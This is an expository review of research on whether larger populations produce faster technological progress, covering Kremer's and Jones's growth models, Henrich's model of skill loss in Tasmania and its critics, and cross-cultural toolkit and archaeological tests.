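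Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared the population density of 147 present-day countries in 1500 with the number of years since people there took up farming. After allowing for differences in soil, latitude, access to water and continent, they found that a country that had farmed for 1 per cent longer was about 1.1 per cent more densely populated. To check whether an early start was a cause, they used the number of domesticable wild species in each region to predict when farming began. This raised the estimate to about 2.1 per cent in the 96 countries with data. Countries that started farming earlier also tended to have better communications and transport in AD 1000, but their incomes per person in 1500 were not significantly higher.

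These findings support the half of Kremer's model in which better technology leads to more people rather than higher incomes. Ashraf and Galor point out that the findings don't test the other half, in which more people lead to better technology. The findings also strengthen the rival explanation. Countries on the same continent had been in at least indirect contact for thousands of years, yet those that had farmed for longer were more densely populated, so the length of the head start mattered in addition to the size of the landmass.

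Density is only an indirect measure of technology. In *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?*, Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010) instead recorded which techniques people in the area of each present-day country used in 1500, before Europeans brought their own. The techniques include ploughs, steel, paper, firearms and the magnetic compass, and the records were combined into an index from 0 to 1. The index averaged 0.86 in Europe, 0.66 in Asia, 0.32 in Africa, 0.14 in the Americas and 0.12 in Oceania.

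Comin and colleagues' index puts the Old World far ahead, as Kremer does, but it puts the Americas barely above Oceania. This is partly because its list leaves out things that people in the Americas did well, such as their calendars. The index is also biased towards large countries, because each country gets the score of its most advanced culture and a large country contains more cultures to choose from.

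They also found that countries with better technology in 1000 BC tended to have better technology in 1500, even among countries on the same continent. They suggest that existing techniques make new ones easier to adopt. For example, experience with metal casting helps a printer make type. If so, an early lead can last without a larger population. In the idea production equation, this would appear as a higher φ, not as an effect of L.

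One study seems to contradict the idea that a larger pool of people helps. In *Isolation and Development*, Ashraf, Galor and Özak (2009) studied the Old World excluding sub-Saharan Africa, and measured a country's isolation by the average overland travel time to its capital from everywhere else in the Old World. This ranged from 5.5 weeks for Georgia to 12.1 weeks for Malaysia. After they allowed for geography, the time since farming began and the distance to leading cities, each additional week went with a 38 per cent higher population density in 1500. They suggest that isolated societies had to develop their own techniques and suffered fewer invasions.

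The result is weaker evidence against Kremer than it looks. Overland travel time is a poor measure of contact for a country like Malaysia, where Malacca was a busy port in 1500. Unlike Tasmania, all these countries had some contact with their neighbours. In the same analysis, countries farther from the nearest leading city were less densely populated, as one would expect if people gained by learning from others. Still, the study suggests that more contact is not always better.

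### Why numbers predict poorly among connected societies

Once societies can learn from one another, the model no longer predicts that the larger one will be more advanced. Kremer notes that this holds even if techniques spread very slowly. Comparing Belgium with Zaire, he attributes Belgium's advantage to the schooling and social institutions that let it use foreign inventions.

China is the most important case. In 1500 it had about 110 million people and Europe had 81 million, according to the estimates in Kremer's appendix. Yet Comin and colleagues give Western Europe a score of 0.94 and China 0.88, whereas in 1000 BC China led by 0.90 to 0.65. India, with 105 million people, scored only 0.70 in 1500. The gap between Europe and China was still small, and it reflects which techniques people used, not where they were invented. Europeans scored well partly because they used gunpowder and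 paper, which are Chinese inventions. Europe moved much further ahead during the industrial revolution, although by 1800 China had 330 million people and Europe 180 million.

In 1800, then, China had 1.8 times as many potential inventors as Europe. With λ equal to 1, Europe could make up for this if its people were 1.8 times as productive at research, and differences in schooling, income or institutions could easily produce a gap that large. No plausible difference of this kind would have allowed the Tasmanians to keep up with the Old World, which had over 1,200 times as much land. Population should therefore predict technology well when societies differ enormously in size and have no contact, but poorly when they are similar in size and share most of their ideas.

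Kremer accepts this limit for comparisons between countries and over short periods. His model requires only that differences in institutions average out in the long run. They won't average out if larger populations tend to develop better or worse institutions.

### How much Jones attributes to institutions

Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, tried to measure the contribution of institutions to the growth of technology in the world as a whole. He multiplied the labour force L by π, the share of output that goes to inventors as prizes, patronage or patent income. In his model, people move into research until it pays as well as other work, so π is also the share of workers who look for new ideas:

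new ideas = δ π^λ L^λ A^φ

Here δ is a constant, and he set λ to 3/4 and φ to 1/2. The table compares the average number of new ideas per year in several periods with the average between 25,000 and 10,000 BC, and gives the factor by which each term raised the average.

| Period | Rewards to inventors | Population | Earlier knowledge | New ideas per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000–10,000 BC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
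| 5000 BC–AD 1 | 27 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 39 |
| 1000–1500 | 17 | 27 | 2.3 | 1,027 |
| 1500–1900 | 39 | 38 | 2.6 | 3,834 |
| 1900–2000 | 245 | 108 | 4.2 | 110,467 |

By the twentieth century, people were producing about 110,000 times as many ideas a year as in the first period. Jones attributes a factor of 245 to better rewards, 108 to the larger population and 4 to earlier discoveries that made research easier. Because these factors multiply, it is fairer to compare their logarithms. On that measure, rewards account for 47 per cent of the increase, population for 40 per cent and earlier knowledge for 12 per cent. Up to 1900, rewards and population had contributed almost equally.

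The split depends heavily on the model, because nobody has measured rewards to inventors over 27,000 years and Jones had to infer them from population. For each period, he set π, which represents those rewards, so that simulated population growth exactly matched the historical estimates. Anything else that raised growth, such as schooling, scientific method or cheap coal, is therefore counted as better rewards.

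When even a π of zero produced too many people, he kept it at zero and lowered productivity, as a war or famine might. As a result, nobody in the simulation invents anything between 500 BC and AD 600, a period that includes much of classical Greek science and the Chinese invention of paper. π is therefore not a reliable measure of rewards, though rewards may still have mattered.

The choice of λ matters just as much. When λ is 3/4, doubling the number of researchers raises output by only 68 per cent. If λ were 1, as in Kremer's simple model, the same population growth would account for a factor of about 510 and rewards for about 50, making population growth the larger factor instead of the smaller one. Jones based his value on estimates of the return to research in modern economies, and nobody knows whether it applies to prehistory.

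Jones also ran the simulation with rewards held at their nineteenth-century level. The industrial revolution still happened, but more than 300 years later. On his assumptions, population growth would eventually have been enough to cause it, and institutions largely determined when it happened. But he treats the world as a single society, so his simulation cannot explain why Europe overtook China.

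In Jones's equation, rewards and population increase each other's effect. If the share of people who work on new ideas rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent, a society of 1,000 gains nine inventors and a society of 100 million gains 900,000. He suggests this is why good institutions did so little for living standards in the ancient world and so much in the twentieth century.

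## Henrich's model of skill loss and the dispute over Tasmania

In Kremer's model, even a tiny isolated population keeps everything it has invented and slowly adds to it. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that a small population can lose skills it once had. In his model, most people who learn a difficult craft end up worse at it than the person they learned from, and only a large population reliably produces the few learners skilled enough to offset this loss. He used the model to explain why Tasmania, the smallest inhabited region in Kremer's comparison, had so few kinds of tools.

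### Copying the most skilled person

Suppose N young people want to learn to make bows. They all try to copy the best bow-maker of the previous generation. Most do worse than her, because they can see what she does but not everything she knows. A few do better, through a lucky mistake or an experiment that works. The next generation copies the best of these learners, and so on. N is the effective population for this craft, which excludes anyone who never learns to make bows.

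Henrich used two numbers to describe how well a craft passes from one person to another. α is how far the most common result falls below the expert's skill, and β is how widely the results are spread. A craft with many hidden steps has a high α. β is high when learners interpret what they see in very different ways, which helps preserve the skill because the next generation copies the best result and ignores the failures. Henrich assumed that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail that statisticians use for the highest values in large samples.

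With this distribution, the best of N people is on average β ln N above the mean, where ln is the natural logarithm. The people who copy her end up on average α − 0.577β below her. Average skill therefore changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

It rises if N is above the threshold

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

and falls if N is below it. For a hard craft with α/β at 8, the threshold is about 1,670 learners. For an easy craft with α/β at 5, it is about 83. The table gives the change in average skill per generation, in units of β.

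| Learners | Hard craft (α/β = 8) | Easy craft (α/β = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| 1,000 | −0.5 | +2.5 |
| 4,000 | +0.9 | +3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | +6.4 | +9.4 |

If the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, people gradually get worse at the hard craft but keep getting better at the easy one, though more slowly. The model therefore predicts that a shrinking society will lose its most difficult techniques first and may keep improving its simple ones.

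In Henrich's example of a hard craft, α/β is 9, and he described 4,000 learners as enough for slow improvement. His formula puts the threshold at about 4,550, so skill would decline slightly in a group of 4,000. This slip doesn't affect the argument, but the threshold rises quickly with α/β, since each additional point multiplies it by 2.7.

The model has no upper or lower limit on skill. In his online tutorial *Model 9*, Mesoudi simulated it and found that average skill rises or falls indefinitely, by about the same amount in every generation. He suggests letting α increase with skill, since a better bow is harder to copy. Skill then stops rising when α reaches β(0.577 + ln N). If α is proportional to skill, four million learners would settle at a skill level only about 1.8 times that of 4,000 learners. The skill gap between two isolated societies of unequal size would then widen for a while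 before becoming constant.

### The effect of doubling the population

In Kremer's simple model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, whereas in Henrich's model the improvement in skill depends on the logarithm of N. Suppose that each gain of β in skill at the hard craft raises A, the level of technology in Kremer's equation, by 1 per cent. If the number of learners doubles from 4,000 to 8,000, the growth rate of A rises from 0.9 to 1.6 per cent per generation. If the number doubles from four million to eight million, the rate rises only from 7.8 to 8.5 per cent. In Kremer's model, either doubling would double the growth rate.

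Additional learners therefore matter most near the threshold, where they can turn loss into gain, and much less far above it. This is because everyone copies the same expert and only the best result counts. The best of eight million attempts is usually only a little better than the best of four million. The logarithm comes from the Gumbel distribution. As N rises, the best result would improve even more slowly with a normal distribution, and faster with a distribution that has a fatter upper tail.

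This does not refute Kremer, because Henrich measures skill in one craft, on a scale without natural units, while Kremer measures the technology of a whole society. A larger population can also practise more crafts. If a society had ten times as many people and ten times as many crafts, with the same number of learners in each, every craft would improve at the old rate and the society would make ten times as many improvements. The total effect of population size could then be proportional even though the effect within each craft is logarithmic. Henrich's model does suggest sharply diminishing returns from having ever more people copy and improve the same technique.

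### The Tasmanian record

People walked to Tasmania from the Australian mainland about 34,000 years ago. A strait has separated the two for at least 10,000 years and is now about 200 km wide. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Tasmania had roughly 4,000 inhabitants. Since men and women practised different crafts, and children and old people rarely took up new ones, Henrich estimated that N, the number of people learning a given skill, was about 800 to 1,000.

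According to Henrich, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools. They hunted with one-piece spears, stones and throwing clubs. The Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these tools and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets, sewn bark canoes and multi-pronged spears.

The Tasmanians' ancestors made some things that later Tasmanians did not. Bone tools appear at Tasmanian sites from at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape in the north-west, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers about 7,000 years old, and fifteen for every bone tool in layers about 4,000 years old. By 3,500 years ago, bone tools had disappeared. People probably used some of these bone tools to sew warm clothing. Mainlanders in the south wore fitted cloaks of possum skin, but Europeans saw Tasmanians wearing only wallaby skins tied over the shoulders, with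 grease and ochre on their bare skin.

Fishing is a more doubtful case. Fish bones are common at sites between 8,000 and 5,000 years old, and by one estimate fish supplied about a fifth of the meat. No fish bones date from after about 3,800 years ago. European visitors wrote that the Tasmanians were astonished to see them catch fish and refused to eat any. But the archaeologist Everett Bassett has argued that the early fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich objects that seal bones remain common in the later layers, where fish bones are absent. He adds that his argument does not depend on fishing, because it would be just as puzzling if people on a cool island with plenty of fish had never learned to catch them.

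Stone tools improved slightly over the same period. They became smaller and finer, and people brought the stone from farther away. This fits the model if stone tools were easier to copy than the tools that disappeared.

Henrich compares Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, to answer archaeologists who think the Tasmanians dropped tools because they did not need them. The Fuegians lived ten degrees farther south, in a similarly wet and windy climate, and also hunted seals, birds and land mammals. Yet they had bows, barbed spears, nets, snares, fishing lines, sewn capes and moccasins. Making a bone-tipped arrow took fourteen steps and seven tools. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger populations to the north, whose baskets and clothing resembled theirs. The Fuegians also lacked pottery, fishhooks and spear-throwers,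 which Henrich attributes to their partial isolation.

He finds a similar case nearer to Tasmania. About 5,500 Tiwi lived on two islands 50 km off the north coast of Australia and had little contact with the mainland. When the anthropologist Wendell Oswalt compared the food-getting tools of 23 foraging peoples by counting the types of tools and the parts in each, the Tiwi and the Tasmanians tied for last.

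Henrich accepts that a small society can also lose a craft by accident, like the band with a single canoe-builder, but thinks this cannot explain why useful techniques stayed lost for thousands of years. After an accident, someone should eventually reinvent the technique, and others should take it up. In his model, people may reinvent the technique repeatedly, but their skill decays again each time because there are too few learners to keep it.

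### Whether the Tasmanians lost difficult crafts

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, deny that the Tasmanian record fits the model. They argue that bone points are the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters, shell necklaces and some stone tools that were harder to produce. They also mined and traded ochre, and handed down a large repertoire of songs, dances and stories. If small numbers were the cause, these skills should have disappeared before bone points did.

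The two sides describe Tasmanian boats differently. Vaesen and colleagues list seaworthy bark canoes among the difficult things Tasmanians made. Henrich calls the boats crude rafts that women sometimes had to pull along while swimming, and contrasts them with the Fuegians' sewn canoes and paddles. The two descriptions could be true of different boats, but people can clearly disagree about how difficult a skill is when they already know whether it survived.

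The end of bone points also has a simpler explanation. Andersson and Read (2016), in *The Evolution of Cultural Complexity*, point out that, with one exception, the points come from very cold periods, when people needed sewn clothing. After the Ice Age, a plain skin cloak was enough. They add that no evidence shows the points getting worse before they disappeared, although Henrich's model predicts a gradual decline in skill. Henrich's comparison with the mainland partly answers the clothing explanation, since people in southern Australia, which is milder than Tasmania, continued to make warm clothing. His comparison with Tierra del Fuego is less useful because the climate there is colder.

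Andersson and Read also suggest that the Tasmanians may have avoided fish because fishing was a poor use of time. According to a 1911 study, the Tasmanian diet had plenty of protein but too little carbohydrate. The main fish at some early sites was lean, so it would have supplied more protein but little fat, while shellfish contain some carbohydrate. This argument could explain why people stopped trying to catch fish, but it doesn't explain as easily why they refused fish that Europeans offered them. Henrich thinks that people who have never seen anyone eat fish will find it disgusting.

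The evidence that the Tasmanians lost difficult skills is therefore weak. It consists mainly of one simple tool, the clothing that people may have made with it, and fishing that may never have taken place. The much longer list of things that only mainlanders had is better established, but the Tasmanians may never have had those things to lose. Henrich himself writes that they had either lost them or never developed them. If mainlanders invented or adopted a tool after the sea rose, Tasmanians would have had no chance to learn about it from them. That would support the claim that a larger group of people who learn from one another gains more techniques, but not that a small group loses those it has.

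In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied to the rest of the critique but left the details of the Tasmanian record for a separate paper. They regard Tasmania as one of many examples and think little in the theory depends on it.

### Whom people copy

In Henrich's model, every learner finds and copies the most skilled person in the whole population. Vaesen and colleagues object that nobody learns this way. In many small societies, most people learn crafts from their parents. Others copy what the majority do, or learn from whoever is available. In their simulations, population size had no effect on skill if learners copied only their parents or only the majority. If learners copied people at random, population size had an effect only within a certain range of sizes.

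Henrich had considered part of this problem in his original paper. If learners copy the best person a proportion p of the time and their parents otherwise, his formula becomes

p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

With p at 0.1, skill rises or falls a tenth as fast as with p at 1, but the threshold is unchanged. The formula gives no change in skill at p = 0, when everyone copies only their parents, but population size has an effect at any p above zero. Henrich and colleagues therefore regard a population that copies only from parents as a special case.

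A low p would also make the timing of the Tasmanian changes easier to explain. With α/β at 8 and 1,000 learners who all copy the best person, average skill falls by about half of β per generation, or one standard deviation in two or three generations. But bone tools remained in use for at least 6,500 years, or about 260 generations, after the sea cut Tasmania off. If p were 0.05, a fall of one standard deviation would take about 50 generations, or 1,250 years.

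However, this formula assumes in effect that children who copy their parents lose no skill on average, since otherwise skill would fall when p is zero. It is hard to see why so much skill should be lost when people copy an expert and none when they copy their parents. If the loss is the same in both cases, improvements depend on the pN learners who seek out the best person. With p at 0.1, the threshold would then be roughly ten times higher, and a population below it would again lose skill quickly. The share of people who learn from experts therefore matters more than Henrich's formula suggests.

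Field studies indicate that this share is above zero. Henrich and colleagues argue that people usually learn in two stages, first from their parents and later from others who are clearly better. Aka foragers in Central Africa said that they had learned most skills from their parents. But young men also learned to hunt from great elephant hunters, and the Aka had recently adopted the crossbow, which their parents could not have taught them to use if nobody in the previous generation used it. The anthropologist Robert Aunger found that adults in the Congo Basin also named their parents as the source of their food taboos, but that their taboos often differed from their parents'. People therefore probably overstate how much they learned from their parents.

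Copying the majority is less of a problem for the model because people can combine it with copying success. A young hunter might choose the three best hunters and then copy whatever two of them agree on. In laboratory tasks where some choices clearly work better than others, people mostly copy success. They follow the majority more when the goal is to coordinate with others. Toolmaking is more like the tasks where some choices work better. These studies make it reasonable to assume that some people learn from the most skilled person they can find, but they don't provide a value of p for any prehistoric society.

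### What makes a craft complex

Henrich treats a craft as complex if it is hard to copy. Vaesen and colleagues note that other scholars define complexity by the number of parts in a tool, or by how much the parts depend on one another. In a model that uses the second definition, population size has an effect only under certain conditions. Henrich and colleagues reply that it does have an effect in the same model when learners copy the best person. They add that Henrich's theory is about skill, and that the number of parts is only a rough measure of it. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it leaves open whether archaeologists can recognise from its remains a craft that was hard to copy.

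Andersson and Read identify a more serious gap. Henrich's equation describes how well people practise a craft of fixed difficulty α, but not how a society moves from difficult tools to simple ones. To explain that move, Henrich has to assume that people will abandon a craft once they become bad enough at it, and that the society had crafts close to the limit of what its population could sustain. The limit for α/β is about 8.9 with 4,000 learners and about 7.5 with 1,000. A fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000 therefore endangers only the crafts between these limits, and a society with no such crafts would lose nothing.

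A craft may also become easier to copy as skill declines, because a badly made bow can be a simpler bow. People would then continue with a cruder version of the craft rather than lose it altogether. Mesoudi's suggestion that α should rise with skill has the same consequence, although Andersson and Read think he confuses skill with complexity.

To test the model on Tasmania, someone would have to estimate α and β for bone points, baskets and canoes without considering which of them survived. Henrich hoped archaeologists would do this by teaching people to make such things. Without these estimates, his supporters and critics can each judge the difficulty of a lost craft to suit their own argument.

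### Practice and the number of experts

Vaesen and colleagues also object that people can respond to a decline in skill. If a community loses some of its best net-makers, it can spend more time on training or accept the loss. Suppose people who used to catch 100 fish a day with nets now catch 90. They may have fewer people to feed, and they can eat more of other foods or trade with neighbours. They have no obvious reason to give up nets for a simpler method.

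Henrich and colleagues answer that a small loss of knowledge can make a tool useless. People who forget how to make bowstrings have no working bows, and their knowledge of shaping the wood or attaching feathers to arrows is no longer useful. This argument is convincing for tools whose parts all have to work, but less so for something like a basket, which can be poorly made and still hold food.

Their answer doesn't address additional training, which could make a large difference because N affects skill only through its logarithm. In the example with α/β at 8, a fall from 4,000 to 1,000 learners turns improvement into decline. Somewhat better teaching could prevent this by reducing α by about 6 per cent, which would bring α/β just below 7.5. Training takes time from other work, and a very small population would need a much greater improvement. But if one society is four times the size of another,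 differences in teaching could easily matter more than the difference in population.

Read and Andersson (2020), in *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution*, doubt that small societies lack talented people. In a group of 500, about ten people will be in the top 2 per cent for any skill. They argue that the real constraint on foragers is whether a more elaborate tool is worth the effort. Foragers who frequently move have to carry their tools, while those who depend on risky hunts have more to gain from better ones.

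This objection partly misses the point of the model. Someone has to make up for what people lose in copying the best bow-maker, and if that loss is large, ten talented people may not suffice. But Read and Andersson are right that the model requires extreme levels of skill. With α/β at 8 and N at its threshold of 1,670, the best person is on average almost six standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 3.4 under a normal distribution. The hard craft in the example therefore depends on skill having a much longer upper tail than many human traits.

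The Inuit are a difficult case for any general population threshold. According to Andersson and Read, the Angmaksalik of eastern Greenland numbered about 400 and made a harpoon with 36 parts. They were isolated enough from the Inuit farther south to remain genetically distinct, and all of Greenland had only about 6,000 Inuit. This is strong evidence that a few hundred people can maintain an elaborate technology when they badly need it. It doesn't show that they could have developed it alone, since the Inuit brought much of their technology with them from farther west. Andersson and Read report that Henrich now attributes the complexity of Inuit tools to the demands of the environment.

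They conclude that population size may be one of several causes of complex technology, but not the main one. Henrich and colleagues also say that other causes matter, citing clothing and housing, which vary with latitude. The two sides therefore disagree largely about how strong the effect of population size is, which cannot be calculated from the equation without measured values of α and β.

### Estimates from weavers in Tonga

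Bell (2015), in *Linking Observed Learning Patterns to the Evolution of Cultural Complexity*, tried to obtain such values from women weavers in Tonga who were learning a technique new to them. According to Henrich and colleagues, traditional weavers there learned from skilled people other than their parents, and the learners' skill followed a Gumbel distribution more closely than a bell curve. These findings support two of the assumptions that critics had found least plausible.

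Bell used the results to estimate α and β, then varied them to see how learning could affect production of a prestigious woven good. According to Henrich and colleagues, his analysis suggests that weavers could plausibly lose the skill if their instructors were not good enough. But a study of one craft in one society cannot show how hard it was to learn to make bone points or bark canoes, and Tongan weavers had teachers and materials that prehistoric foragers did not.

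The technique impressed members of Captain Cook's expedition in the eighteenth century, but Tongans stopped using it after European contact. Weavers later began to reconstruct it from a tattered museum specimen. This loss shows more clearly than the Tasmanian record that a society can forget a valued and difficult craft. But European contact also changed what people wore, traded and valued, and weavers may have stopped passing on the technique because fewer people wanted the product. The case is therefore weaker evidence that a small population caused the loss.

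## Tests of group size in toolkits and laboratory groups

Henrich predicts that societies in which more people learn from one another will have more kinds of tools, and more elaborate ones. Researchers can test this prediction without measuring α or β. Anthropologists have done so by comparing the toolkits of many societies, and psychologists by giving the same task to groups of different sizes.

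### Counting tools and their parts

Most of the comparisons use Oswalt's method of counting the types of food-getting tools and the parts in each. A pointed digging stick has one part, and a spear with a stone head, a wooden shaft and a binding has three. People who had only these two tools would score 2 for variety and 4 for complexity.

The number of parts is only a rough guide to skill, since a boomerang has one part but is hard to make well. More parts don't always make a better tool. Inuit seal hunters tied floats to their harpoons so that a wounded seal could not easily dive. Vaesen and colleagues point out that, beyond some number, extra floats would only have made the harpoon harder to use. The counts therefore measure how elaborate a toolkit is, and only indirectly how much food it brings in.

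### Islanders and farmers

In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific island societies. Islands suit this test because the sea limits contact, so the census population is closer to the effective population than on a continent. Malekula had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tools, while Hawaii had about 275,000 people and 71 kinds. A line fitted to the logarithms of population and number of tool kinds has a slope of about 0.27, so an island with twice as many people had, on average, about 20 per cent more kinds of tools. The relation holds without Hawaii, and the slope is then slightly steeper.

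Kline and Boyd also recorded whether each society had much or little contact with other islands. Four of the five with much contact lie above the fitted line, and four of the five with little contact lie below it. Chuuk, for example, had 9,200 people, much contact and 40 kinds of tools, whereas Manus had 13,000 people, little contact and 28 kinds. But the Trobriand Islanders had 8,000 people, much contact and only 19 kinds. The pattern is what the theory predicts, but ten societies are too few to measure the effect of contact confidently.

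Mark Collard and colleagues found a similar relation in a larger sample of 40 farming or herding societies in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013). On logarithmic scales, population size accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of tool types and 39 per cent of the variation in the number of parts. When they added measures of environmental risk to the analysis, population size was still the only significant predictor.

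These two studies are the best evidence from toolkits that population size affects technology, but both results could have other explanations. In a Malthusian economy, better tools lead to more people, so the correlation would appear even if population size had no effect on invention. Comparing societies at a single time cannot distinguish the effect of tools on population from the effect of population on tools.

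A different objection, from Vaesen and colleagues, is that larger societies usually have more specialists, such as smiths and carpenters, who practise one craft for most of their working lives. Specialists can master more difficult techniques, so toolkits may become more complex even as fewer people learn each craft and its effective population shrinks. Neither study controlled for this. The objection counts against Henrich's explanation of the correlation, but less against the broader claim that larger populations help toolkits become more complex, because a district of 20,000 people can support a full-time smith more easily than a village of 200 can.

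### Hunter-gatherers and the risk of hunger

The results are different among hunter-gatherers and fit Read and Andersson's view that people who depend on risky hunts have more to gain from elaborate tools. Someone who depends on a few weeks of seal hunting has good reason to spend days making a harpoon with a detachable head, a line and a float, whereas someone who can gather roots all year loses little if a spear misses.

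*Tool use as adaptation* describes a study in which Collard and his colleagues tested this idea on North American hunter-gatherers around the time of their first contact with Europeans. Groups in riskier environments had richer toolkits, whereas population size had mattered more among food producers. In *Risk of Resource Failure and Toolkit Variation in Small-Scale Farmers and Herders* (2012), Collard, Ruttle and colleagues had already found that none of their measures of risk had a significant effect on toolkits in 45 food-producing societies. Different factors therefore appear to influence toolkits in the two kinds of society. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* (2023) also notes that population size may predict toolkits better among food producers than among hunter-gatherers.

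Vaesen and colleagues collected all the studies they knew of that tested population size alongside at least one rival cause, such as risk or how often people move camp. Only two of the eight, Kline and Boyd's and the one on food producers, supported an effect of population size. In four of the other six, toolkits varied only with environmental risk. In a fifth, they varied with both risk and mobility. The sixth paper attributed a change in technology to ecological and demographic conditions rather than to population size.

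Henrich and colleagues dispute the count, saying that three of the six negative studies use the same or very similar data and that a fourth contains no statistical test. If both corrections are right, about three independent negative results remain against two positive ones. They also list eight studies that Vaesen and colleagues left out, on subjects including vocabulary, inventiveness in cities and chimpanzee traditions. Few of these are about toolkits, so they do little to settle what happened among human foragers.

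### Who counts as part of the population

Their more important reply is that the negative studies measured the wrong thing. Henrich's theory is about effective population, but the researchers used census figures for small groups that were in constant contact with their neighbours. One sample treated nine Shoshone and four Paiute groups as separate societies, although Shoshone groups intermarried, raided together and held yearly rituals in common. In northern California, the Yurok, Karok and Hupa shared a currency of shells, which came mostly from what is now British Columbia. Henrich and colleagues compare the test to counting the kinds of tools in American cities and expecting the larger cities to have more.

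They also doubt the census figures, nearly all of which came from one book by the archaeologist Lewis Binford. They compared his numbers for 15 Californian groups with those of Martin Baumhoff, who had looked for groups with reliable counts. Their figures matched for only one group. For example, Binford gave 360 people for the North Foothills Yokuts, and Baumhoff gave 3,900. Such errors make a real relation look weaker than it is.

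The amount of weakening depends on a few extreme cases. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between the two sets of 15 figures is about 0.3. Without the Yokuts and the Mono Lake Paiute, for whom the estimates are 170 and 7,032, it rises to about 0.8. Bad census figures could therefore hide a strong effect of population size only if such extreme errors were common in the full samples.

The argument about contact is more convincing, but it could make the theory impossible to refute. Defenders of the theory can say that members of a large population with a simple toolkit did not really learn from one another, and that a small population with a complex toolkit learned from its neighbours. To rule this out, researchers would have to estimate each group's effective population before looking at how many tools it had.

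In principle, researchers could estimate a group's effective population by weighting people according to how likely a learner is to learn from them. Suppose that a valley of 500 people has four neighbouring valleys of the same size, and that a learner is a fifth as likely to learn from any given person in those valleys as from someone at home. The effective population is then 500 + 4 × 100 = 900. The theory would pass the test if effective population predicted toolkits better than the valley's own population did, and fail otherwise.

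The weights would have to come from evidence other than the size of the toolkits. Henrich and colleagues suggest looking for groups that share a language and an ethnic identity, marry among themselves and defend a territory. Archaeologists could also trace obsidian or shell beads to their source to see who traded with whom, or measure the proportion of tool types that two groups share. Peter Jordan and Stephen Shennan did something similar to the latter for Native American groups in western North America, and found that neighbours had more similar technology even after allowing for similar environments. Groups may share tool types for other reasons, but this measure does not depend directly on how many tools they own.

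Languages mark the boundaries between groups more clearly, since people rarely learn words from speakers they cannot understand. Henrich and colleagues cite a study of basic vocabulary in Polynesia in which larger populations gained words faster and smaller ones lost words faster. Both findings match the prediction. However, most words are easy to learn, so the study does not show that small populations lose difficult crafts.

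If the foragers of California were in effect one large population, as the reply about contact implies, then population size cannot explain why some of their toolkits were richer than others, and the differences must have another cause, such as risk. Kremer's model has the same limit, because it predicts technology only for societies that have little contact. A fair test of Henrich's theory would compare whole networks of groups, and there may not be many networks isolated enough to compare.

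Some models imply that misjudging how much contact groups had can greatly change the number of tools they are predicted to have. In *Greater than the sum of its parts* (2017), a larger society invents proportionally more tools and loses each one less often. The number of tools it can maintain therefore rises with the square of population for single inventions, and with the fourth power for tools that combine earlier ones. If two isolated groups of 1,000 people could each maintain ten single inventions, one connected population of 2,000 could maintain forty.

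In the Pacific data, an island with twice as many people had about 1.2 times as many kinds of fishing tools, not the four or sixteen times as many that the model predicts. The islands may not have had time to reach the level their populations could maintain, or contact between them may have evened out the differences. The model may also greatly exaggerate the effect of population size, because it sets no limit on how many kinds of fishing tools are worth having.

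### Population density in the Upper Palaeolithic

Archaeologists have also looked for the effect over time. Complex tools and art became common in Europe during the Upper Palaeolithic, which began there about 45,000 years ago. Similar tools and art appeared earlier in parts of Africa and later in some other regions. In *Late Pleistocene demography and the appearance of modern human behavior* (2009), Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas proposed that the change happened in each region when enough people were in contact with one another.

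Powell and his co-authors used a model like Henrich's, except that learners do not all copy the best person. They first learn from a parent and may then choose someone else, favouring more skilled people. Simulations gave much the same result as Henrich's equation. Powell and his co-authors then used genetic data to estimate Europe's population density when the Upper Palaeolithic began there, and when other regions reached the same density. If density was the cause, complex tools and art should have appeared in each region at about the time it reached that density.

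The dates matched in some regions but not in others, and Powell and his co-authors attributed the mismatches to imprecise population estimates, which came from a single part of the genome. Later estimates from many parts of the genome did not remove the problem. According to Vaesen and colleagues, these estimates place the African transition in a period of population decline between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, and the European one when the population was unusually small. The European result is more damaging because Powell and his co-authors had used Europe's density as the standard for every other region.

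Vaesen and colleagues also object to the method. In the model, skill should improve whenever a population grows, so they think the test should be whether complex tools appeared when growth began. When they applied this test to the original estimates, they found mismatches in sub-Saharan Africa, northern and central Asia, southern Asia and Australia.

Genetic estimates are weak evidence for either side. They describe the ancestors of people alive today, who may not have made the tools in a given region, and they count people who had children together rather than people who learned from one another. The later estimates therefore remove the main support for Powell's explanation without showing that it is wrong.

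Radiocarbon dates provide another record of past activity, since more people usually leave more charcoal and rubbish. In *A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability*, Fajardo, Riris and colleagues (2026) collected 2,083 dates from Colombia. They estimate that human activity grew by about 0.8 per cent per century until roughly 3,600 years ago and by about 11 per cent per century after that. Metalworking and raised fields, which farmers built to keep crops above floodwater, both appeared around the time of this change. The climate was fairly stable then, so they doubt that environmental stress forced people to innovate. They suggest that the number of people exchanging ideas had passed a critical threshold.

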